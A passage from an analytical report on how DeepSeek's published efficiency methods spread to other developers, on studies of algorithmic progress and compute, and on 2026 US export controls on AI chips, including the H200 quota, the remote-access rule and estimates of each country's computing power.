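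Published papers also leave out most failed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and they report similar ratios for Chinese companies. If DeepSeek had the same ratio, V3's 2.8 million chip-hours would imply a total of about 28 million. The published experiments behind its five contributions would make up little more than 1% of that. Barnett acknowledges that his totals are a lower bound on the computing inventors used, but adds that more efficient researchers could have used less.

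### Gains that grow with the computing budget

Gundlach and colleagues found that how much a new method helps depends on the developer's computing budget. They measured this with compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to match an old method's results. A gain of ten means that the new method needs a tenth of the computation.

The gain can depend on C because prediction error may fall faster with one method than with another. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the old method's error at C equal to the new method's error at C ÷ f gives:

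f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

Here k is a constant. The gain is the same at every budget if α and β are equal, but grows with the budget if β is larger. With invented values of 0.075 for α and 0.1 for β, the gain grows as C^0.25, so a thousand times more computation makes the gain 5.6 times as large.

The researchers changed single components of a small transformer and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The researchers also measured the gain from switching to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying all the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the actual total was 7.9-fold.

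They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. A modern transformer and an older version without four later refinements improved at almost the same rate as they grew. LSTMs improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times as much computation to match the transformer at one level of error and 29 times as much at a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Increasing model size and training text in equal proportion instead of favouring size, as the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended, gives another 3.7-fold gain. These two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain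 could be as low as 20-fold.

If gains depend on scale in this way, developers with large budgets benefit most from new algorithms. They are also more likely to discover such algorithms, since a method that helps only at scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

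The figures for 2023 are less certain than the measurements because they are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% alters the multipliers, but the two large gains still account for most of the total. The study does not cover methods introduced after 2023 or the training of reasoning models.

DeepSeek is not a small developer by this standard. V3's pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost 300 times the study's compute budget for 2023. As the total gain falls from 3,360 to 20, it shrinks by an average factor of 2.3 for each tenfold cut in the budget. That loss is measured against LSTMs, which V3's competitors do not use. If two developers both use transformers and one has a tenth of the computation, it is behind by a factor of ten, and the switch from LSTMs adds no further disadvantage.

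The choice of baseline also affects measured rates of progress. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but remains twice as efficient as conventional transformers throughout.

### Tests on two small models

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago had proposed a similar distinction in May 2025. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models but does little for small ones, or even harms them. They used published results to classify the transformer, mixtures of experts and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent. The methods they classified as compute-independent include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and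 rotary position embeddings, which encode the order of tokens.

They tested some of these methods on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on the same collection of web text. The target was the baseline's final error, and a method's gain was 50,000 divided by the number of steps it needed to reach that target. For example, a gain of 1.87 means the model reached the target in about 26,700 steps. If a method never reached the target, they compared it with the baseline at the lowest error the method reached.

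| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

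The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as expected, but neither beat the baseline. (The entry for sparse attention in the larger model looks wrong, because that model reached a lower error than the baseline ever did, so its gain should be at least 1 by the paper's definition.) The gains from layer normalisation and rotary embeddings shrank with size, which fits poorly with the idea that such methods help equally at every scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training long before the models had finished learning.

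They did not test a mixture of experts because their models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues did not test one either and took a twofold gain from earlier research, whereas Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 times. The upper figure is the ratio of Llama's training time to V3's, which also reflects other differences. The estimates therefore differ more than fivefold for the method behind most of V3's saving.

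Compute-equivalent gain also misses part of what DeepSeek did. FlashAttention, which reorganises the attention calculation to reduce memory traffic, cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Its compute-equivalent gain is still 1.00, because the model needs the same number of training steps. Overlapping communication with computation would have a gain of 1 for the same reason. These methods raise u in the simple model of output given earlier, but the measure captures A.

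Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls cannot stop progress but probably slow the most valuable kind. They add that a company with many chips can test more ideas at once, which helps it find even the methods that work on small models.

### Why the studies point to different policies

Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress, while Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing could slow it a great deal. Part of the difference comes from how they weight innovations. Barnett counts the transformer as one of 36 equally weighted innovations. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of all the gains at the 2023 budget to the switch to transformers.

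Their data are more compatible than their conclusions. The transformer was among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that needed the least computation, and its advantage was visible at once. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the original experiments matched a competing translation system with less than a twentieth of the computation. Chinchilla, by contrast, took 1.05 × 10²³ operations, about 2,600 times as many as the transformer. Earlier researchers had reached the wrong scaling rule partly because their models were too small. Valuable discoveries therefore vary widely in how much computation they need, and nobody can be sure in advance how much a given idea will require.

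Barnett's totals mostly cover the compute used for the paper that introduced a method. Other researchers often used more compute later to confirm that the method still worked in large models. A developer with a few chips can therefore produce a promising idea but be unable to tell whether it is worth using in a full training run. Large Chinese laboratories have enough chips for such checks. At V3's speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could repeat all of Chinchilla's computation in about a day and a half. The controls are more likely to reduce how many ideas these laboratories can test at full scale than to prevent such tests.

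*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no public answer to how much computing power limits frontier research. Cunningham and colleagues mention an inconclusive attempt to measure whether additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If they can, a company with few chips and many good engineers loses little.

The three studies also do little to test the induced-innovation hypothesis. Barnett says his data come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of computing. Under a shortage, he expects researchers to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas earlier and look for methods that suit small compute budgets. That could make them more productive, but could also lead them to overlook methods that help only at scale. DeepSeek does not seem to have overlooked them, since it used a mixture of experts, which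 Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent.

### Research spending and patents

Data on firms offer a more direct test, although the studies discussed here do not isolate the effect of the AI chip controls on Chinese developers. In a passage about how Chinese companies adapted, Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies as a sign that controls strengthened the firms they affected. But that study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), covers American and allied companies, not Chinese ones, and examines whether the controls hurt the industry that sells the restricted goods.

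Comparing the two years before and after the October 2022 rule, CSIS found that research spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at others. The affected companies also profited most from the AI boom, which CSIS offers as a possible explanation. Patent data were not yet available for that period. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at others, while research spending rose by about 30% in both groups. These figures do not measure how a shortage affects the buyers.

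In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how Chinese buyers responded to a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had dropped 18 of the 77 product categories on the draft list, so the researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The restricted group's research spending rose by 49.1% relative to the other group, and its patent applications by 41.3%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications in related technologies more than quadrupled.

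This is the best evidence here for induced innovation, since it compares affected firms with similar ones over time. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which goods to drop partly by whether China could buy them elsewhere. Firms that had imported those goods may have had less reason to innovate from the start.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite effect for Chinese firms on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9% compared with those of unlisted firms with similar patent histories, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

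Studies disagree about the effect of a listing. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that a listing increased both research spending and patent applications among companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Differences between the studies' samples may explain part of the disagreement.

The World Bank result suggests that lost contact with American researchers does more damage to innovation than lost supplies. If so, the chip controls may resemble the 2007 rule more than a listing. The controls restricted DeepSeek's hardware but left its engineers free to read American research and, according to the House Select Committee's letter, to get help from Nvidia's staff. It is therefore plausible that they induced some innovation. But research spending and patent counts measure effort better than progress. A firm that has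 to develop a substitute for something it used to buy will spend more on research even if the substitute is no better than the original.

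## Who gains when efficiency methods are published

DeepSeek published many of its methods, so developers with better chips could use them too, however much scarcity contributed to those methods. A Chinese method that helps American laboratories just as much does not close the gap between the two countries, but it can still help Chinese developers reach a capability that Washington wants to keep out of China.

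### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek has released its models' parameters, papers about their design and some of the software that runs them. Anyone with enough memory can use the parameters to run V3, R1 or V4 without training a model. The papers and software help others build their own models.

Much of the software came out in one week. In a notice copied in *Deepseek* (2025), a forum post, the company promised one release a day from 24 February 2025, all of it code that already ran in its online service. The main releases were these:

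| Software | Purpose |
|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Runs latent attention efficiently |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to their experts and collects the results |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers |
| DualPipe | Overlaps communication with computation in training |
| EPLB | Balances the load between experts |
| 3FS | Reads training data quickly from many storage drives |

According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the core of DeepGEMM is about 300 lines long and reaches 1,350 trillion operations per second on chips of the H100's generation. That is 68% of the 8-bit peak, which is the same for the H800 and the unrestricted H100, so H100 owners benefit just as much. *DeepEP* has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. DeepSeek later published DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method for reading only selected tokens that it used in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It also published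 the fused kernel it wrote for V4.

### Who took up the methods

Other Chinese developers were among the first to benefit from DeepSeek's published methods. Moonshot AI enlarged DeepSeek-V3's architecture to about a trillion parameters for its 2025 model Kimi K2, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. In February 2026, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University described a 744-billion-parameter model in *GLM-5*. The model uses both latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which cuts the attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

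GLM-5 shows that a follower can adopt a published method with much less training than the original developer used. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention, while Zhipu's engineers found 20 billion enough for GLM-5. Latent attention was harder to adopt because it performed worse than grouped-query attention until they changed how their training method updates each attention head. They also write that DeepSeek chose V3's number of heads to suit the H800, which makes it "inappropriate for other hardware". They used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduced the arithmetic needed to generate text.

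The French company Mistral AI adopted nearly all of V3's design. Its Large 3, dated 2 December 2025, has 675 billion parameters (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 3*, 2025). Raschka found that its language model has the same architecture as V3, except that it has half as many experts, each twice as large. By the balance condition derived earlier, experts twice as wide need only half as much bandwidth. Mistral AI trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200s, which Chinese companies could not legally buy without a licence at the time.

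The closest copy of DeepSeek's V3 may be a 688-billion-parameter model from the Korean company SK Telecom. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with the same number of layers (61), experts per layer (256) and expert width as V3. It also uses latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The company planned its training around 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200s, which together have a little over half the 16-bit computing speed of the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. Leaving out attention, its pre-training took about half as much arithmetic as V3's. SK Telecom reports results that match or exceed those of strong open models in mathematics and Korean, though better data and newer chips contributed to them as well as DeepSeek's methods.

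Developers have adopted DeepSeek's expert design more widely than latent attention. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, finds that large models now usually use many small experts. The mixture-of-experts models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) follow DeepSeek's expert design but keep grouped-query attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 leading open models and concludes that attention designs are diversifying. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 use latent attention, but others do not.

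Chip makers on both sides of the controls have adapted the software:

- Nvidia published its own library for expert traffic as a branch of DeepEP. On its Grace Blackwell system, the library raised the speed of training V3 from 829 to 943 TFLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek had reached 385 on the H800.
- *DeepEP (AMD version)* keeps DeepSeek's programming interface and credits DeepSeek with the original innovation. AMD's chips can also use *MORI*, a separate library that includes code for expert traffic.
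- In China, Moore Threads' *MT DeepEP* adapts the library to that company's own GPUs. Huawei's engineers studied how DeepSeek served its models on H800s before they designed their own deployment, as Zuo and colleagues describe.

*UCCL-EP* (Mao, 2025) presents a version of DeepEP's functions that works with hardware from several manufacturers. It made training V3 up to 45% faster on 16 servers with AMD chips and raised the output of the serving program SGLang by up to 40% on Nvidia chips with Amazon's network cards. The baselines were other software on the same machines, so the gains are a fair sign of what the method adds on that hardware.

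The best evidence of adoption comes from model reports and measured speeds, but closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of either. Fork counts are weaker evidence. Good First Issue's *deepseek-ai repositories* listed 1,279 forks of DeepEP in 2026, but anyone can make a fork with one click and never run it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

More than a year before the dispute over DeepSeek, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had worked out what falling training costs do to developers of different sizes. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that classified images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Their model has two steps:

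performance = f(h(investment))

The function h gives the number of arithmetic operations that a sum of money buys, which depends on the price and speed of hardware. The function f gives the performance that those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. Export controls lower h for Chinese companies, which get fewer operations for their money or can't buy the chips at all. A published method raises f for everyone who can use it.

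An improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect increases the performance a given budget can buy, so developers with the biggest budgets can go further than anyone has before. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread, while the largest investors stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

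Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer has ten times as many chips as another and that both double their fleets every year. The larger developer can put 100 units of computation into a training run, and the smaller can put in 10. Both then adopt a published method that achieves the same results with a third of the computation, so they can now achieve what would have taken 300 and 30 units before. A certain capability would have taken 400 units before the method was published.

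| | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with old method | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Budget with new method | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 |
| Time to the capability, old method | 2.0 years | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Time to the capability, new method | 0.4 years | 3.7 years | 3.3 years |

The new method leaves the ratio at ten and the lead at 3.3 years, but the smaller developer gets the capability about 19 months sooner.

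### Keeping a lead and denying a capability

A government that wants to keep a lead need not worry much about this result, and may even welcome publication. If the smaller developer had kept its method secret, its budget would have been worth 30 units against its rival's 100, and the ratio would have fallen to 3.3. By publishing, it gave up that advantage. DeepSeek's openness therefore helped American developers keep their lead, to the extent that they lacked equally good methods.

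The 19 months are a loss for a government that wants to deny China a capability, but publication is only part of the reason, because DeepSeek could use its own methods whether or not it published them. Publication matters more for other Chinese developers, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, and for developers in other countries that Washington may worry about.

How long export controls can deny a capability depends on how fast algorithms improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold per year. At the highest rate, a tenfold gain would take less than seven months instead of the two years calculated earlier. Barnett also expects limits on training computation to become unworkable if progress continues until a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

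Releasing a model's parameters gives others access to its capabilities almost immediately, and the developer can't recall the copies. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Pilz and colleagues leave such releases out of their basic model, which assumes that developers have only the capabilities they train themselves.

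*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of language-model research papers using a single family of models in 2026 chose one with public parameters. Of those papers, 60.5% used Chinese families, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, which is about 27% of all the single-family papers. These researchers gain access to the models' abilities, but most are not trying to train a rival model.

A lead is also worth less when performance on a task is near its ceiling. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with ten times the computation can hardly do better. Pilz and colleagues note that error rates are also very low in face recognition. If some forms of surveillance are near their ceiling, American laboratories' larger budgets give them no useful lead there, and China already has the capability. In direct contests such as financial trading,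 however, even a small advantage in performance can be worth a great deal.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that whoever leads can use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build defences. For example, better models might find and repair weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. A constant lead gives little protection in such a field, so the access effect matters more.

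Heim also wrote two of the 2025 defences of the export controls discussed earlier, so they are not independent support for this model. The argument is mostly arithmetic and depends on whether both developers gain by the same factor.

### Where the gains are unequal

A method that hides communication by running it during computation helps most where communication is slow. Suppose a job needs an hour of computation on either developer's chips, plus an hour of communication over slow links or 15 minutes over fast ones. Hiding all the communication doubles the output of the developer with slow links but raises the output of the developer with fast links by only 25%. If the developer with fast links also has ten times as many chips, its output falls from 16 times the other's to ten times. Publishing such a method can therefore remove the penalty for slow links, but not the advantage of having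 more chips.

The controls did not slow InfiniBand, so for methods aimed at it, the real difference is smaller than in this example. American owners of H100s could use much the same remedy as DeepSeek.

V3's design suits fast links especially well. Nvidia says its software for spreading experts across the NVL72's 72 chips works for both DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large 3. It reports a tenfold gain for Mistral's model over the H200. That figure also reflects faster chips and low-precision arithmetic, and Nvidia sells the system, but the R1 measurements described earlier support the same conclusion.

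Developers with large fleets of chips may gain more from methods whose benefit grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If one developer had 10 times the effective compute of another, and a new method quadrupled the larger developer's effective compute but only tripled the smaller's, the ratio between them would rise from 10 to 13.3. Pilz and colleagues add that the biggest investors have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap even when everyone uses the same algorithms.

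Closed laboratories have a further advantage because they can read DeepSeek's papers without publishing their own. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If the larger developer in the example combines the public threefold gain with a secret twofold one, its advantage rises to twentyfold. Pilz and colleagues note that methods also spread through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs, so the secret may not last.

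A developer that publishes a method loses exclusive use of it, but others test and improve it for free. Tencent's network engineers contributed speed improvements to DeepSeek's DeepEP in April 2025, according to SourcePulse's *DeepEP by deepseek-ai*, and DeepSeek can also use Nvidia's branch of the code. *DeepSeek-V4* builds on methods that others had published, including the Muon optimizer, which speeds up training, and hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between a model's layers.

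DeepSeek's own results suggest that the gap in models can be much smaller than the gap in chips. The V4 paper says the model's reasoning trails the best closed models by about three to six months. If algorithms improve threefold per year, six months of progress is equivalent to only a 1.7-fold increase in computation. The comparison is rough, because closed laboratories also enlarge their training runs in that time and the estimated lag is based on a limited set of tests. DeepSeek may also benefit from others' discoveries or from distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of stronger ones. Larger companies may use many of their chips to serve users or to run experiments that add little to any one model.

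### Whether governments can restrict publication

The US Export Administration Regulations exclude technology and software that someone has made public without restricting further distribution, with exceptions for some encryption software. Posting a paper or code openly on the internet is enough to qualify. An American company therefore needs no licence to send a Chinese customer a training method it has already posted, though it may need one to send unpublished chip technology.

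The short-lived Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 followed this principle. It would have controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models but not published parameters. In any case, American law can do little to restrict methods that Chinese engineers invent and publish in China.

Beijing could do more to restrict the export of efficiency methods. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. DeepEP, latent attention and the V4 parameters should therefore stay available. New open-source exports of the listed technologies would go through simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said that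 most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The draft leaves past publications alone but gives officials a way to delay or stop future ones. DeepSeek has tended to release its code the day it finishes a model, and even a simple licence requirement could make a company hesitate to do that. A strict policy would also hurt China, because Zhipu and Moonshot learned from what DeepSeek had published publicly. Officials would need some way to share methods among Chinese companies without the methods leaking abroad.

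Barnett considers a much broader restriction, in which governments limit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. He thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require something like this, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine limits on computation. Inspectors could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the field and interview them about their work. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, governments could run secret programmes, and watching people would be much less useful if AI systems did research themselves. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

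For a government that only wants to change the balance between rivals, keeping its best new methods secret could be enough. The benefit would last only until a laboratory in the rival country found an equally good method, and that laboratory would not have to disclose it.

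## The tightening of chip supply in 2026

A published method helps anyone with enough chips to use it, so the case for the controls depends on how many chips Chinese developers have access to. That number changed several times in 2026. In January the US government opened a legal route for H200 sales. In November it restricted the rental of chips abroad, and Nvidia stopped shipping to China. These changes partly test whether the controls constrain Chinese developers by limiting their total compute. The effect is hard to isolate because American AI companies were also trying to keep their models' outputs out of Chinese developers' training data.

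### A quota for the H200

The Trump administration approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. Before the rule took effect on 15 January, officials started from a presumption of denial for such chips. They now consider each application individually if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 35,500, is far above the limit. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, so the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could hope to buy legally had become 6.7 times as fast.

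Exporters must report a chip's link bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on either.

The rule does limit the number of chips, because an exporter has to certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia could therefore fill the reported Chinese orders for two million H200s only after shipping four million to American customers. The Bureau says it wants to keep China's advanced computing capacity from overtaking that of the United States. In the simple model of output given earlier, the old limits on links affected u and the limits on speed affected c, while this quota limits N directly. The quota only loosely limits the overall ratio of Chinese to American computing capacity, because it covers one product at a time and American companies can also buy B200s, which Chinese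 companies can't.

Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen the customers who use its chips remotely. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The easier policy applied only to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in another country still faced a presumption of denial.

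### Owning chips abroad and renting them

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre was elsewhere. Some became unsure whether this requirement still applied after May 2025, when the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion framework, which had moved it to another part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice.

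The guidance dealt with who receives the chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent them in someone else's data centre. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. Renting out a chip in Malaysia to a company in Beijing therefore needed no licence, though shipping the same chip to Beijing did.

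The government narrowed this gap with a rule announced on 15 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and effective from 19 November. The rule controls the supply of chips rather than their rental. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

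The threshold corresponds to very different numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | about 55,900 | 215 |

With 758 H100s running at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, a developer could repeat all of DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. Pre-training V4-Pro would take more than a year, not counting the computation for attention. For serving, eight H200s have enough memory to hold V4-Pro and ten sessions of a million tokens each, so a small site could run many copies of the model. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs more than serving.

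Better algorithms will weaken this restriction. If they improve threefold in a year, a developer with 758 H100s could then train a model as good as V4-Pro in a little over four months.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the government as saying that these countries carry an unusually high risk of diversion to unauthorised destinations. Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

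Two legal questions remain open. Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's statements about past rentals open to challenge, because they cast doubt on arrangements that companies had thought lawful. According to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Nvidia stops shipping

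Beijing was still blocking purchases of the H200 in the spring, but sales picked up later in the year. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, that is 60,000 to 120,000 chips.

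On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or for how long. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He was back in charge by early December, but Nanos and colleagues do not expect his return to restore the earlier policy.

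Other companies went further than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there they could not deliver servers already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for such projects on hold. If the reports are right, fear of breaking the rule had reduced the supply of rentable chips before the February deadline, and before any licence decision did.

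### How much computing power each side can use

Huawei's output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. But Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so the gap in the computing power available to them is much smaller.

The largest uncertain item is the stock of chips that reached China despite export controls. Nanos and colleagues put it at more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW), not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. SemiAnalysis compares the number of accelerators leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and attributes much of the difference to China. Public trade figures offer some support. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of that gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes servers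 without AI chips. But SemiAnalysis also finds that servers in some of this trade average $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach.

These public figures account for at least $11 billion in 2026, by the same estimate. At $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, this would buy 275,000 to 550,000 chips, which would draw very roughly 0.5 to 0.8 GW. The rest of the 1.5 GW must come from earlier years or from data that SemiAnalysis sells only to subscribers. Some of the 2026 trade may also have been in licensed H200s. The estimate is plausible, but outsiders can check only part of it.

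Converting gigawatts to chips requires an assumption about power. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 GW is enough for 1.1 million of them. If the chips are all B200s at 2 kilowatts each, there are 750,000, with the computing speed of about 1.7 million H100s. (If SemiAnalysis counts only the power of the chips themselves, both results roughly double.)

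The other sources can be expressed in the same unit:

| Source of chips in China | Basis of the estimate | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 | McGuire's median case to Epoch AI's estimate | 0.9 to 1.5 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips | 1.5 GW at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip | 1.1 to 1.7 million |
| Licensed Hopper chips, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion at $20,000 to $40,000 per chip | 0.06 to 0.12 million |

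Older legal purchases might add as many as 600,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023 would have paid for at most 450,000 H800s at $20,000 each, and even a million H20s have only the computing speed of 150,000 H100s. China's total is between two and four million H100 equivalents, excluding rented chips and the output of smaller Chinese chip makers.

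American supply can be estimated from Nvidia's production. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 equals about 870,000 H100s. If Nvidia makes 25 times as much, its output equals about 22 million. If American companies get between half and four fifths of that, they would gain the equivalent of 11 to 17 million H100s in one year, or about three to eight times China's whole stock. Both the multiple and the share are assumptions. The true gap is probably wider, since this estimate leaves out the chips American companies bought before 2026 and those Google designs for itself, though chips that Chinese companies rent abroad narrow it.

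On these figures, Huawei's chips supply perhaps half or less of the computing power inside China. Before November, the restrictions limited Chinese companies less than production figures suggest, because Nvidia's chips made up much of the difference. If imports and rentals stopped completely, Chinese companies could add only domestic chips, and American companies would add about 13 to 20 times as much computing power each year at 2026 production rates. This calculation is rough, but it shows why November's changes could matter more than the earlier limits on interconnect or memory.

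National totals are a poor guide to any one laboratory's resources, because in both countries many companies share the chips and most of the chips are used to serve users. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei accelerators are a tiny number compared with either total.

### Rented chips and distillation before November

Chinese models had come close to the best American ones by the time supply tightened. DeepSeek placed V4 about three to six months behind, and the Deccan Chronicle article describes Chinese laboratories as creeping ever closer to their American rivals. This lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would predict, though efficient engineering may not be the reason. If algorithms improve threefold per year, a developer with a third to an eighth of its rival's computing power should be one to two years behind. At tenfold per year, it would be about six to eleven months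 behind. DeepSeek's lag is at or below the bottom of the second range.

Adaptation may explain part of the difference, but Chinese developers also rented chips in other countries and trained on the outputs of American models.

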